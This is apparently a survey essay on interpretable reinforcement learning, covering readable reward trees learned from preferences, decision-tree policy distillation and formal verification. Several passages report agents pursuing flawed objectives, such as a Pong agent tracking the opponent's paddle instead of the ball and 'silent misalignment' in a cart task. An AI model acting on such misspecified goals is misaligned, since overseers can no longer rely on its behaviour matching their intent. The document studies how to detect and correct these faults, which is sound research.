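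He wants anyone who claims interpretability to say which kind they mean, but he doesn't conclude that regulators should give up on it. Rudin accepts that no single definition suits every field, and points out that the same is true of performance, which has many measures that researchers choose from to suit the task.

A regulator could likewise require, for example, that the jet's policy be a decision tree with at most 20 leaves that tests only named flight measurements. Without the condition about measurements, a developer could submit a three-leaf tree that tests a "danger score" computed by a neural network. Vagueness is therefore a good objection to a general law that demands only interpretability, but not to a detailed standard for a particular task. The regulator would still need evidence that a 20-leaf limit helps people find mistakes.

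### Whether people meet the same standard

Human decision-makers are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics expect too much of automated decisions, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people can be. People often misunderstand their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. The argument is that if we let judges and doctors make decisions despite this, we shouldn't demand more transparency from a machine.

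Zerilli and colleagues still want explanations, but of the kind people give one another. We might say that a pilot turned left because she wanted to keep the target in view and believed it was moving left, without describing her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* also draws on Dennett's theory, presenting it as a qualified defence of such everyday explanations.

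Training makes an agent pursue high rewards, so it seems natural to explain its behavior by its goals. Such an explanation is only as good as our knowledge of those goals. In the recorded situations, the car that relied on its dashboard light would have seemed to have the goal of driving safely. Explanations that refer to goals are also little help with technical faults. If a broken sensor makes the jet fly too low, an engineer needs to trace the fault to the sensor, and knowing that the jet's goal was to stay high doesn't help.

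Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the comparison for another reason. He argues that even if machines are as transparent as people, their hidden processes are more dangerous. Human thinking is fairly stable and similar from one person to the next, while AI systems change quickly and differ in their designs, data and goals. As an extreme example, he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's AI that turns the universe into paper clips to carry out its instructions, which no human would choose to do. He also worries that AI will discriminate, and hide it, in new ways.

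Hill's argument doesn't depend on the paper clips. An examiner who has tested hundreds of pilots has a fair idea of what the next one might get wrong. An examiner would have learned little about one taxi network from how another performed on the extra jobs. But engineers can run an exact copy of a network through millions of simulated flights, which they could never do with a pilot. Opaque machines may therefore be harder to predict from experience with similar systems but easier to test.

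If those tests showed that a network crashed far less often than pilots do, requiring a readable policy that crashed more often than the network would lead to more deaths. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, quotes researchers who warn that stricter transparency standards for more accurate algorithms could harm social welfare. It adds that developers need to provide clear evidence that their algorithms are more accurate. That seems right, and for an agent the evidence would have to cover rare situations.

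### Three questions that divide the positions

The choice between readable and opaque models depends first on whether readable ones perform as well. If they do, London's argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque model, and Babic and colleagues would have little reason to object to a readable one. If they perform much worse, even Rudin's stronger mandate would allow the opaque model, since it applies only when performance is equal. The comparison may come out differently for reward functions and policies.

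People also disagree about whether explanations of opaque models are faithful. Faithfulness matters a great deal to anyone who would approve an agent because of an explanation. It matters less for a counterfactual explanation of a loan decision, which people can check by rerunning the model. It hardly matters to Babic and colleagues, who already distrust explanations and would rely on trials.

The remaining question is whether people make better decisions with readable models or with explanations of opaque ones. Hatherley and colleagues expect understanding to help doctors use a model's advice, while Babic and colleagues fear that explanations will make doctors overconfident. The people responsible for an autonomous agent must decide whether to approve it, when to intervene and how to correct it. A readable model helps with these decisions only if they can find its mistakes.

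## Can a readable reward function be learned from preferences?

Researchers have learned readable reward functions from preferences in simulators, usually with a program instead of a person judging the behaviour. Most of the evidence concerns reward trees, which are decision trees with a reward in each leaf. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced them, and Bewley and colleagues then improved the method and applied it to the jet.

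Earlier work mostly used linear functions or neural networks. A linear reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It is easy to read, but it can't express a sudden penalty like the one for flying below an altitude of 50. A neural network can express almost any reward function, but nobody can read it. A tree can express thresholds and combinations of them, and one with about 20 leaves fits on a page.

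Trees are harder to fit than networks, however. Training improves a network by changing its weights slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. This doesn't work for a tree's tests, because a slight change to a threshold usually has no effect, and otherwise moves a step of the flight into a different leaf. Bewley and Lecue therefore fitted the tree in separate stages. Bewley and colleagues refined the procedure into the four-stage version described here.

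### From comparisons to a tree

The algorithm first estimates the return of each whole flight. It chooses the values that make the recorded preferences most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula, so flights that win comparisons get high estimates. It also rescales the estimates to be all positive or all negative, which makes the finished tree easier to read.

A reward function has to score single steps, so the algorithm next spreads each flight's return over the leaves its steps fall into. For any given tree,

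reward of a leaf = sum over trajectories of (return ÷ length × steps in the leaf) ÷ total steps in the leaf

Suppose trajectory A has a return of 10 over 10 steps, or 1 per step, and trajectory B has a return of 2 over 10 steps, or 0.2 per step. A spends 8 steps in a leaf and B spends 2, so the leaf's reward is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.84. If the tree has only one other leaf, it holds A's other 2 steps and B's other 8, and its reward is 0.36. Adding up the rewards along each trajectory gives returns of 7.44 for A and 4.56 for B. The order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 8 to 2.88.

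This formula gives every step of a good flight equal credit, including the bad steps. Bewley and Lecue tried more elaborate ways of assigning credit and found them less robust. The simple formula works when bad steps average out over many flights. When they don't, the tree can reward something that merely often accompanies success, a problem called causal confusion.

The third stage grows the tree from a single leaf, which gives every step the same reward. The algorithm tries splitting the leaf on every feature, at every midpoint between recorded values. It keeps the best split, then repeats this on the new leaves. Bewley and Lecue chose the split that most reduced the variance of the per-step estimates within the leaves. Bewley and colleagues instead chose the split that most reduced the number of comparisons in which the tree fails to give the preferred flight a higher return.

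The two rules can disagree. In the example, a split that separated A's 8 steps from B's 2 would remove all the variance in that leaf. But the tree already ranks A above B, so the split would correct no preferences and the newer rule wouldn't choose it. The older rule is very fast to compute, but it fits the preferences only indirectly. Both rules evaluate one split at a time, so they can miss two splits that would help only in combination.

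Growth ends when no single split helps or the tree reaches 100 leaves. The algorithm then prunes the tree by removing splits one at a time until a single leaf remains, and keeps the version with the lowest value of

share of preferences mispredicted + α × number of leaves

With α set to 0.005, as in the aircraft experiments, an extra leaf has to correct at least 5 preferences in every 1,000. CORELS uses the same kind of trade-off to find short rule lists.

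The algorithm learns the reward while the agent trains. After each flight, the judge compares it with some earlier ones, the algorithm grows a new tree from all the preferences so far, and the agent uses that tree on its next flight. Bewley and Lecue had modified the existing tree each time, but Bewley and colleagues found that this could lock in a poor early structure.

### Trees learned from people's preferences

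Bewley and Lecue tested their original version of the method on four simple simulated tasks, using 600 to 620 comparisons for each, which would take a person about an hour. In one experiment, 62 people compared recordings of an agent's behaviour. Agents trained on the resulting trees learned to land a small spacecraft and balance a pole, and did only slightly worse than agents trained on preferences from a program. They failed to drive a car to a goal or find food in a maze.

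Bewley and Lecue traced the car's failure to particular tests in its tree, but only after the agents had failed. Every recording began with the car facing right, so goals on the right were easier to reach, and most of the successful cars had driven straight ahead. The tree penalised leaving a narrow corridor in front of the starting point, and inside the corridor it gave some reward for facing away from the goal. Some of the resulting agents made no attempt to reach the goal.

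In another experiment, one person judged the agent's behaviour while it was still learning. The first reward tree for the spacecraft gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. The researchers had stopped updating the tree after 100 episodes, before the person could correct this. When they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the new tree penalised falling faster than a set speed, and the agent landed softly. The timing of the comparisons therefore mattered a lot, and it would also matter for an opaque reward model.

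### The aircraft experiments

Bewley and colleagues moved to harder tasks and used a program instead of human judges. Besides Chase, their agents had to turn and fly in formation with a jet on a straight course (Follow) and approach a runway (Land). The program always chose the flight with the higher return under a formula the researchers had written, such as the one for Chase. The learning algorithm received only these preferences. For each task and type of reward model, the researchers used 1,000 preferences over 200 flights and repeated the experiment ten times. The neural networks had the same inputs as the trees.

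Only the reward is readable in this experiment. The agent plans its actions ten steps ahead, using five neural networks to predict how the jets will move. It needed less than an hour on Follow, while an agent that learned by trial and error needed about 50,000 flights and nine hours to do as well. A human judge would have spent most of those nine hours waiting.

To measure the cost of learning the reward, the researchers compared three agents by their returns under the written formula:

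regret ratio = (agent given the formula − agent given the learned reward) ÷ (agent given the formula − random agent)

A ratio of 0 means that the agent given the learned reward did as well as the agent given the true one, and 1 means that it did no better than an agent acting at random. For example, if the agent given the Chase formula has a return of −400, the agent given a tree −480 and the random agent −2,400, then the tree agent falls short of the formula agent by 80 and the random agent by 2,000. The ratio is 80 ÷ 2,000, or 0.04.

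The table gives the median regret ratio over ten repeats, with the best repeat in brackets.

| Task | Neural network | Tree split on mispredicted preferences | Tree split on variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The networks had the lowest median on every task, and the newer splitting rule did better than the older one. A negative ratio means that the agent scored higher on the formula than an agent that was given the formula. This can happen because planning is imperfect, and a learned reward sometimes guides it better than the formula does.

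A ratio as small as 0.04 can still matter, because random flying is so bad that the gap is large. In the invented example, the agent loses 80 points per flight because of the tree, nearly the penalty for one step below the altitude floor.

The trees did worst on Follow, which has the simplest reward formula. The formula is linear, and a tree can only approximate a slope with steps of constant reward. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees may fall less far behind as the true reward becomes more complicated, though they say this needs more testing. A linear reward function, which people can also read, could have matched the Follow formula exactly, so the result on Follow is stronger evidence against trees than against readable reward functions in general.

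Reward models that predicted preferences better didn't always produce agents that flew better. On Follow and Land, the trees whose splits were chosen to reduce mispredicted preferences predicted the judge's choices more accurately than the networks did, but the agents trained on them had higher regret. A developer who compared the reward models only by their accuracy on preferences would have chosen the trees.

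The researchers also made the judge less reliable. Both kinds of model still performed adequately until the judge was wrong about 20% of the time, and both did nearly as well with a quarter of the data. The performance gap between them mostly narrowed as conditions got worse. This is encouraging for work with real pilots, but random errors are easier to average out than a bias that many pilots share.

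### Reading the Chase tree

Bewley and colleagues examined one Chase tree in detail, the best of the ten by regret. It has 17 leaves and tests all four quantities in the formula (distance, sighting error, roll and altitude), broadly in the right direction. It gives a low reward below an altitude of exactly 50, a threshold the algorithm inferred from preferences alone.

The tree doesn't contain the ideal distance of 20. Its lowest distance threshold is 43.3, so its distance tests give the same result for a jet 20 units behind its target as for one 40 units behind. The formula gives the second jet 20 fewer points a step. Bewley and colleagues think the judge may have made too few comparisons that depended on this difference, and that choosing the comparisons more carefully might help.

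The tree also tests features that the formula doesn't use. For example, it penalises the jet for moving away from its target, whereas the Chase formula considers only the distance. This is causal confusion, but it may have been useful, since a jet moving away will soon be too far away. The agent given this tree slightly outperformed the agent given the formula.

One leaf oddly gives a high reward when the jet is more than 73 units from its target, which is much too far. Only one recorded step falls into this leaf, and it comes from the eighth-best of the 200 flights. The formula for leaf rewards gave that step the same credit as the rest of the flight.

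The leaf for flying below 50 has much better support, with 30 steps from four flights. The judge made 49 comparisons between a flight that entered this leaf and one that entered the neighbouring leaf instead, and preferred the second flight every time. A reviewer could reasonably trust this leaf and delete the odd one. Tracing a neural network's reward back to particular judgments in this way would be very hard.

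The tree can also show how it scored a flight. In one recorded case, the reward rises over the first 16 steps as the jet closes in, then falls sharply when the jet drops below 50. A trainee pilot could follow that explanation without knowing machine learning.

The agent that used this tree still flew below an altitude of 50 in 8 of 500 flights. The fault could lie in the agent's planning or in the tree. One of the tree's other leaves groups good steps with several that the formula scores very badly, and Bewley and colleagues suggest splitting that leaf at an altitude of 50. A reviewer could check the tree for such flaws, but would have to test the agent to find planning failures.

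Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, report the same three tasks and regret figures, again with an artificial judge. Their paper explains the method more fully but isn't an independent test of it. They say collecting preferences from pilots would have been costly and complicated, and leave it to future work. They also propose learning a separate tree from each expert, so people could see where experts disagree.

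### How much the features contribute

The trees used 30 features that summarise each step, such as the distance between the jets and the sighting error, rather than the 37 numbers that describe the two jets. The researchers defined these features after consulting aerospace engineers. The judge's formulas used only these features, so the algorithm had to choose the right ones and find thresholds for them, but never had to discover a new concept.

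Precalculated features help the tree a lot. With them, it can test an angle such as the sighting error in one step. A tree that tested raw coordinates one at a time would need many splits to approximate the same angle, and few people could recognise the angle in the result. Real pilots may also care about something the features leave out, which no tree built from them could express directly.

In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) tried to avoid hand-made features. In the simpler version of their trees, each test multiplies every input, such as the brightness of each pixel, by a learned weight and turns the total into a probability of taking the left branch. Small changes to the weights therefore have small effects, so the whole tree can be trained by the same method as a neural network.

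Such a tree can produce a soft reward, which is the average of its leaves' values weighted by probability, or a hard reward, which is the value of the most likely leaf. If a tree has a single test that sends an image left with a probability of 0.7, and its left and right leaves are worth 1 and 0, the soft reward is 0.7 and the hard reward is 1. People can trace a hard reward along one path, but a soft reward depends on every leaf.

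Kalra and Brown's first test was balancing a pole on a moving cart. A program supplied the preferences, ranking behavior higher when the pole stayed upright and the cart stayed within the limits of its track. Agents trained on the tree's hard rewards got the full score of 200, while agents trained on a neural network's rewards scored 156. But when the cart started near the edge of the track, scores fell to about 8 with the tree and 21 with the neural network. An agent trained on the true reward still scored 172.

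The tree was no less wrong than the network, but it was easier to check because the reason for its error was visible before any agent had trained on it. Most of the tree's tests were on the pole's angle, and none clearly marked the limits of the track. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached those limits, so the preferences contained little information about them. Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment" because the agent performs well in ordinary tests despite having the wrong objective.

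Kalra and Brown then used grids of handwritten digits, in which the agent earned the value of each digit it visited. A program again supplied the preferences. With digits from 0 to 3, agents trained on hard rewards earned 95% of the best possible return, compared with 99.5% for a neural network. With all ten digits, the figures were 93% and 98%, but the tree now had 15 tests, and they found it hard to interpret.

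The loss in performance was much larger on two Atari video games, where the preferences came from an existing public dataset. Performance here means the average score of the middle half of the runs.

| Game | Best tree, hard reward | Best tree, soft reward | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 64.1 | 94.9 | 254.9 |

The Atari trees were also less readable than their shape suggests. Each test contained a small neural network, so Kalra and Brown had to infer its meaning from the game frames it sent left or right most confidently. These post-hoc explanations could be mistaken.

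The tree was still useful because researchers could read it and find a fault before training. In Beam Rider, the player shoots enemy ships, and the screen flashes yellow when one explodes. The tree gave no reward for the flash, apparently because the screen also flashes when the player loses a life. Agents trained on this reward moved to the side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on the neural network's reward did the same, but the researchers couldn't identify that fault before training. However, they already knew how the game awards points, which makes a wrong reward much easier to spot than in a new task.

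Meaningful features therefore seem to matter at least as much as the choice of a tree. Trees with about 20 leaves came fairly close to a network's performance when they used such features, but trees without them either performed much worse or became hard to read on all but the simplest tasks. We can't estimate the size of the effect because the studies differ in too many other ways. Repeating the aircraft experiments with raw measurements instead of the 30 features would give a better estimate.

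### Newer ways to learn a readable reward

Some recent methods ask experts for more than features. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, have an expert write the task's rules in a formal language, then learn only how much weight to give each rule. For the jet, two such rules might be to stay above 50 and to stay within 40 units of the target. At any moment, its score would be

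score = the smaller of w₁ × (altitude − 50) and w₂ × (40 − distance)

With both weights at 1, a jet at an altitude of 60 and a distance of 35 scores 5. If w₂ rises to 3, it scores 10. But a jet at an altitude of 45 has a negative score for any positive weights. Unlike a reward tree, this reward function guarantees that a flight that breaks a rule never ranks above one that keeps them all, though preferences can still change the order of the safe flights.

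The method depends on someone writing good rules. Karagulle and colleagues also used it to rank Formula 1 cars, learning from the results of three past races at Monza. The learned formula put 85% of pairs of cars in the right order for the 2025 race, including cars that failed to finish. When the researchers removed the rule about lap times, accuracy fell to 65%, even though the formula fitted the past races better than before.

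Some formulas built from weighted rules can't represent every set of preferences, whatever their weights. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rules and four trajectories. The trajectories have 24 possible rankings, but changing the weights can produce only 7 of them. Joining two separately weighted copies of the formula with "or" makes all 24 possible without changing which trajectories obey the rules, but the longer formula is harder to read.

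Other researchers are working on how to choose the questions people answer. *DT-PBO* (2025) describes a readable tree that learns from comparisons and helps choose the next one, and *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to design problems with several competing goals. Both methods compare single items, so neither has to divide credit among the steps of a flight. But Bewley and colleagues thought that choosing informative questions might have revealed the ideal distance of 20.

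*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes learning from people's reasons as well as their choices. A pilot who said "too low" would rule out many false explanations of a preference, including some that cause causal confusion. But pilots often can't say why one flight is better. In *ICPL* (2024), a language model writes reward functions and revises them after people compare the resulting behaviour. If the final function is a short formula, people can read it as easily as the one for Chase, without needing to fit a tree.

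### What would settle the cost

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* explains opaque reward functions instead of learning readable ones, on the grounds that readable ones may perform worse. The aircraft results support that concern only weakly, because the loss in performance was small on two of the three tasks and a linear function might have avoided it on the third. The Atari results support it more strongly. Neither provides much evidence about the loss when experts supply the preferences and no written formula exists.

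A better test would use real pilots. One group would compare flights, and researchers would learn three reward functions (a tree, a linear function and a neural network) from the same number of comparisons. The network should be allowed to use the raw measurements, since a developer who didn't care about readability would have no reason to restrict it to 30 features. A second group of pilots would compare flights by agents trained on each reward, without knowing which reward each agent was trained on. The researchers would also count dangerous events, such as flying below the altitude floor, in situations chosen to be rare and difficult.

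Engineers should also get a chance to read the tree and correct it before the final test. Such corrections helped Rudin's team with the electrical grid, and a test that leaves the odd leaf in place would not measure that benefit. The researchers would need to record how long the corrections took and whether the engineers found the mistakes without knowing the right answer in advance.

With 400 comparisons between the corrected tree's agent and the network's, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. If the second group preferred the tree's agent about half the time, and it caused no more dangerous events than the network's, then making the reward function readable would have made the agent little or no worse in this setting. If they preferred the network's agent 70% of the time, the readable reward function would have produced a worse agent, though it would still be unclear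 whether the tree or the features were responsible.

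## Can a readable policy match a neural network?

People who can read the reward function still need to know what the agent will do. The jet trained on the Chase tree sometimes dropped below an altitude of 50 although the tree penalised this, and nobody could read the neural networks it used for planning. If a decision tree controlled the jet, people could read exactly when it would climb or dive.

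Researchers usually get a decision-tree policy by training a neural network and then training the tree to copy it. The trees do about as well as the networks on simple control tasks, but often much worse on simulated walking robots. On small problems, at least, much of the performance gap can come from the copying rather than from the limits of trees.

### How VIPER copies a network

Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER, the best-known distillation algorithm. A simpler method, fitting a tree to the network's choices in recorded flights, teaches the tree only about situations the network gets into. If the network never takes the jet below 80, a tree that makes a small mistake and lets the jet sink to 60 has no examples to follow, so it may make a worse mistake and crash.

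VIPER avoids this by collecting examples from the tree's own flights:

1. Fly with the current tree and record the states it reaches. (The first round uses the network, because there is no tree yet.)
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the whole collection, picking a state more often if a mistake there could be costly.
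5. Fit a new tree to that training set and go back to step 1.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. In a 2025 comparison of distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues found that collecting examples from the simple policy's own runs worked better than copying recordings of the network, on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

The fourth step gives each state s a weight:

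weight = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected return if the network chooses every action from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and the network chooses every later action. The weight is therefore the largest drop in expected return that one wrong action could cause.

Suppose two states are each worth 10. The first is a dive close to the ground, where the worst action leads to a crash and a return of 0, so its weight is 10. The second is level flight at a safe height, where the worst action still yields 9, so its weight is 1. VIPER draws the first state ten times as often as the second. A small tree has only a few tests, and with these weights the fitting algorithm tends to use them on the dive.

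The weight is fairly crude because it ignores which mistake the tree is likely to make. If the dive had three possible actions, worth 10, 9.9 and 0, and the tree confused only the first two, the state would still have a weight of 10.

Even so, possible loss is a better guide than the number of disagreements with the network. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a corridor-like example. Say the agent starts in the middle, with an exit worth 30 near the left end and another worth 29.5 at the right end. The best policy walks left for eight steps and turns down through the exit. A policy that always goes left agrees with it on nine of ten steps, but walks past the exit and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right earns 29.5 but disagrees with the best policy on nine of ten steps, so counting disagreements would favor the policy that always goes left.

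It is less clear how much the weights help in practice. On the Atari version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score with the weights, and 7,967 nodes without them. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) tested their own method, INTERPRETER, on the same game and found that trees of the same size scored about the same on average with or without weights. They suggest this may be because their trees can compare two inputs in a single test, or because they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. In the 2025 comparison, however, the weighted version did best on Atari games.

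Teams of agents need a further change. If two jets fly together and VIPER copies each one's network separately, each tree learns to fly with a partner that behaves like a network rather than a tree. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang et al., 2022) instead grows the trees together and discards training examples in which too few of the team's trees would choose the right action. In three simulated tasks, its agents coordinated better than agents whose trees were fitted separately.

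### What a small tree lets engineers prove

Computers can check a tree much more easily than a network. Bastani and colleagues showed this with a toy version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent and the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen. The game ends if the ball gets past the paddle. The state is five numbers: the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities and the paddle's position. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that kept the ball in play for the maximum of 250 steps in tests.

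A tree with a perfect test score could still lose from some starting position, because there are infinitely many and testing can't try them all. The proof covers all of them by dividing the game's states into a finite number of regions, in each of which a linear formula gives the next state. This is possible because the ball moves in a straight line between bounces, a bounce only reverses one of its velocities, and the tree chooses the same action for every state that reaches a given leaf. Between bounces, for example, the ball's next height is its current height plus its vertical velocity.

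The researchers then set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves up or down by at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to fall all the way and come back. If the ball returns from every starting point in the upper half, it will keep returning and never get past the paddle.

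They gave the formulas to Z3, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The conditions were that the ball starts in the upper half, moves according to the formulas and fails to return in time. If no state satisfied all three, the tree could never lose. But Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it.

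The researchers fixed this in two ways. In the first, they traced the failure to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer one. In the second, they lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved that the controller never loses, and every check took less than five seconds. The longer paddle makes the game easier without correcting the tree, and an aircraft's task can rarely be made easier in this way. The researchers could add the test, which corrects the controller itself, because they could see what the tree was doing.

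The original network didn't lose from that starting position, so copying it into a tree may have introduced the fault. But the researchers could determine whether the tree would lose from any other position, while they had no way to do so for the network.

The proof assumes that the ball loses no speed, bounces perfectly and always moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step. Those assumptions are true of the toy game because the researchers wrote it. They had no equations for the Atari game, so they couldn't prove that the 769-node tree always wins. They could only calculate how far the inputs can change before the tree changes its action. This took under three seconds for each of five states. A comparable check on a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and hadn't finished after an hour for the fifth. Such a check shows that small sensor errors won't change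 the action, but the action may still be bad.

Another proof concerns a cart that has to move right while balancing a pole. A tree with a single test got a perfect score, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up. However, the proof covers only the first ten steps from nearly upright starting positions, and it uses a linear approximation of the physics. For a version in which the cart should settle at a fixed point, Bastani and colleagues found that neither the tree nor the network was stable. The tree still had a perfect score because the score required only that the pole not fall. To prove stability, they had to train a new tree from a different kind of controller, and that proof covers only a small region around the goal and an approximation of the physics.

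A similar proof for the jet would need equations for how the jet flies and limits on how its target can turn. The proof would apply to a real jet only as far as that jet obeyed the equations.

Engineers can also verify trees that nobody could understand as a whole, such as the one with 769 nodes. Kohler and colleagues therefore criticise using verification times as evidence that trees are more readable than networks, especially since engineers verify the two with different software. But they found that small networks took less time to verify than larger ones, so simplicity speeds up verification even when the policy is a network.

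### A misplaced goal in Pong

A proof can rule out only the failures that someone thought to specify. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a failure in ordinary Atari Pong that nobody had been looking for.

Their agents have to base every decision on concepts that people understand. Software first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. A fixed set of functions then calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these concepts alone, and VIPER turns it into a decision tree.

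The tree for Pong moved the agent's paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and made little use of the ball's position. The game's programmers had made the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's position a more reliable input.

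To check this reading, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The tree's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary neural networks. The networks had learned the same shortcut, but their saliency maps had looked sensible because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

Delfosse and colleagues retrained the agent without the opponent in its inputs, and it then played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Kohler and colleagues later fixed a Pong agent without retraining. Their method, INTERPRETER, writes its trees as short Python programs. One of the six tests in the Pong program used the opponent's height, which they replaced with the ball's height. The edited program scored as well as before in the normal game and kept that score when the opponent stood still after returning the ball.

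Other edits can make up for a bad reward function. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine and is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives points for every enemy destroyed and none for bringing up just one or two divers. INTERPRETER's agent rescued at least one diver in only 18.6% of cases. After the researchers added one line that sends the submarine up, it did so in 98.5%. The reward function was still wrong, so an agent that trained on it again would not be rewarded for keeping the new behaviour. In the game Kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues addressed a similar problem by changing the reward function. Their agent had learned to punch monkeys for points instead of climbing to save its baby. After they added a reward for getting closer to the baby, the agent completed the level.

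These repairs were easy partly because the tests referred to named objects instead of pixels. The agents read the objects' positions from the game's memory, which real systems can't do. In another experiment, the software missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, and agents still learned to play about as well on every game but Kangaroo. But those agents chose their actions with neural networks, so the experiment doesn't show that the trees would still work with these errors.

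Across nine Atari games, the readable agents did at least as well as networks that learned from pixels, and slightly better on five. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because the researchers gave the readable agents more help, removing inputs they considered unimportant and, in some games, adding rewards. In Skiing, for example, the agents reached human scores only with extra rewards for speed and for approaching the flags. Without those rewards, both the networks and the object-based agents did worse than random.

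### How much performance distilled policies lose

In 2025, Kohler and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using about 40,000 distilled policies, which imitate larger neural networks. The policies belonged to 15 classes: linear formulas, five sizes of ordinary decision tree, five sizes of decision tree whose tests combine several inputs, and four sizes of small neural network. The researchers judged each policy's readability by its running time and size.

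No policy class gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task. The best choice was a small neural network for landing a simulated spacecraft and a tree for Pong. On simple control tasks, the distilled policies almost always matched the originals. They did worse on average on simulated robots and Atari games, but that average covers all 15 classes, including many policies too small for the task. None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, where the state consists of 180 numbers. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

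That result for Seaquest doesn't necessarily contradict Delfosse and colleagues, whose readable agent slightly outscored a network on the same game. A tree can beat a weak network without playing well, so a comparison with one particular network can't replace a fixed standard like the score of 2,000 that Kohler and colleagues used for solving the game.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The table shows average scores (higher is better) and leaves out two tasks about driving a car up a hill, on which the scores were nearly equal.

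| Task | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 488 | 500 |
| Swing up a two-part arm | −86 | −84 |
| Hold a pendulum upright | −207 | −174 |
| Land a spacecraft, engines on or off | 233 | 149 |
| Land a spacecraft, variable thrust | 236 | 262 |
| Swimmer (robot) | 355 | 355 |
| Half-cheetah (running robot) | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 1,815 | 3,917 |

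The tree outscored its teacher network at landing with simple engines, perhaps because the network had learned quirks that a simpler policy removed. But the trees for the half-cheetah and the walker lost about half their teachers' score, and the walker's results varied widely from run to run. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves is probably the cause, though a tree of that size is already far too big to read.

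Other results for the half-cheetah look better. Bastani and colleagues got within about 4% of their network with a tree of 9,757 nodes. INTERPRETER matched its network with at most 64 nodes, but failed on the walker and on a hopping robot. The studies used different networks and allowed different kinds of test in their trees. Ringer and Tokic also describe fitting their trees to examples that the network generated, which may have left out situations that only the tree gets into. Their loss on the half-cheetah therefore doesn't show how much performance a tree must lose.

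A decision tree's performance depends heavily on which tests it can use. INTERPRETER's trees can test the difference between two inputs, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games, while even large trees that tested one input at a time fell far short of the networks. Delfosse and colleagues similarly found that removing precalculated relations, such as distances, hurt their trees on six of nine games but hurt neural networks on only one, since a network can calculate distances itself.

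*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) replaces the tree with a set of linear formulas, each attached to a reference point among the possible states. The agent uses the formula whose point is nearest to its current state. If a formula chooses poor actions in part of its region, according to the network's value estimates, the algorithm adds another point there.

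One of their policies drives a car out of a valley. The engine is too weak to climb the right-hand hill directly, so the car first has to roll back up the left-hand one. Near the bottom, the formula is

force = −1.846 × position + 39.945 × velocity − 1.567

When the car is at rest at position −0.5, the force is about −0.64, which pushes it left. When it returns through that point at a velocity of 0.03, the force is about 0.55, which pushes it right. The formula builds up the car's swing, which anyone can check with a calculator. The policy has only three such formulas, and the last one is full force to the right.

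With an average of about six formulas, these policies scored 90.8 on the car task, compared with 93.7 for the network. With about 56 formulas, they scored 155 at landing a spacecraft, compared with 162 for the network. On a two-legged walker with 24 inputs, they needed about 117 formulas and still scored only 226, compared with the network's 313. Few people could make sense of 117 formulas in 24 variables, so on this task the method lost much of its readability as well as some performance.

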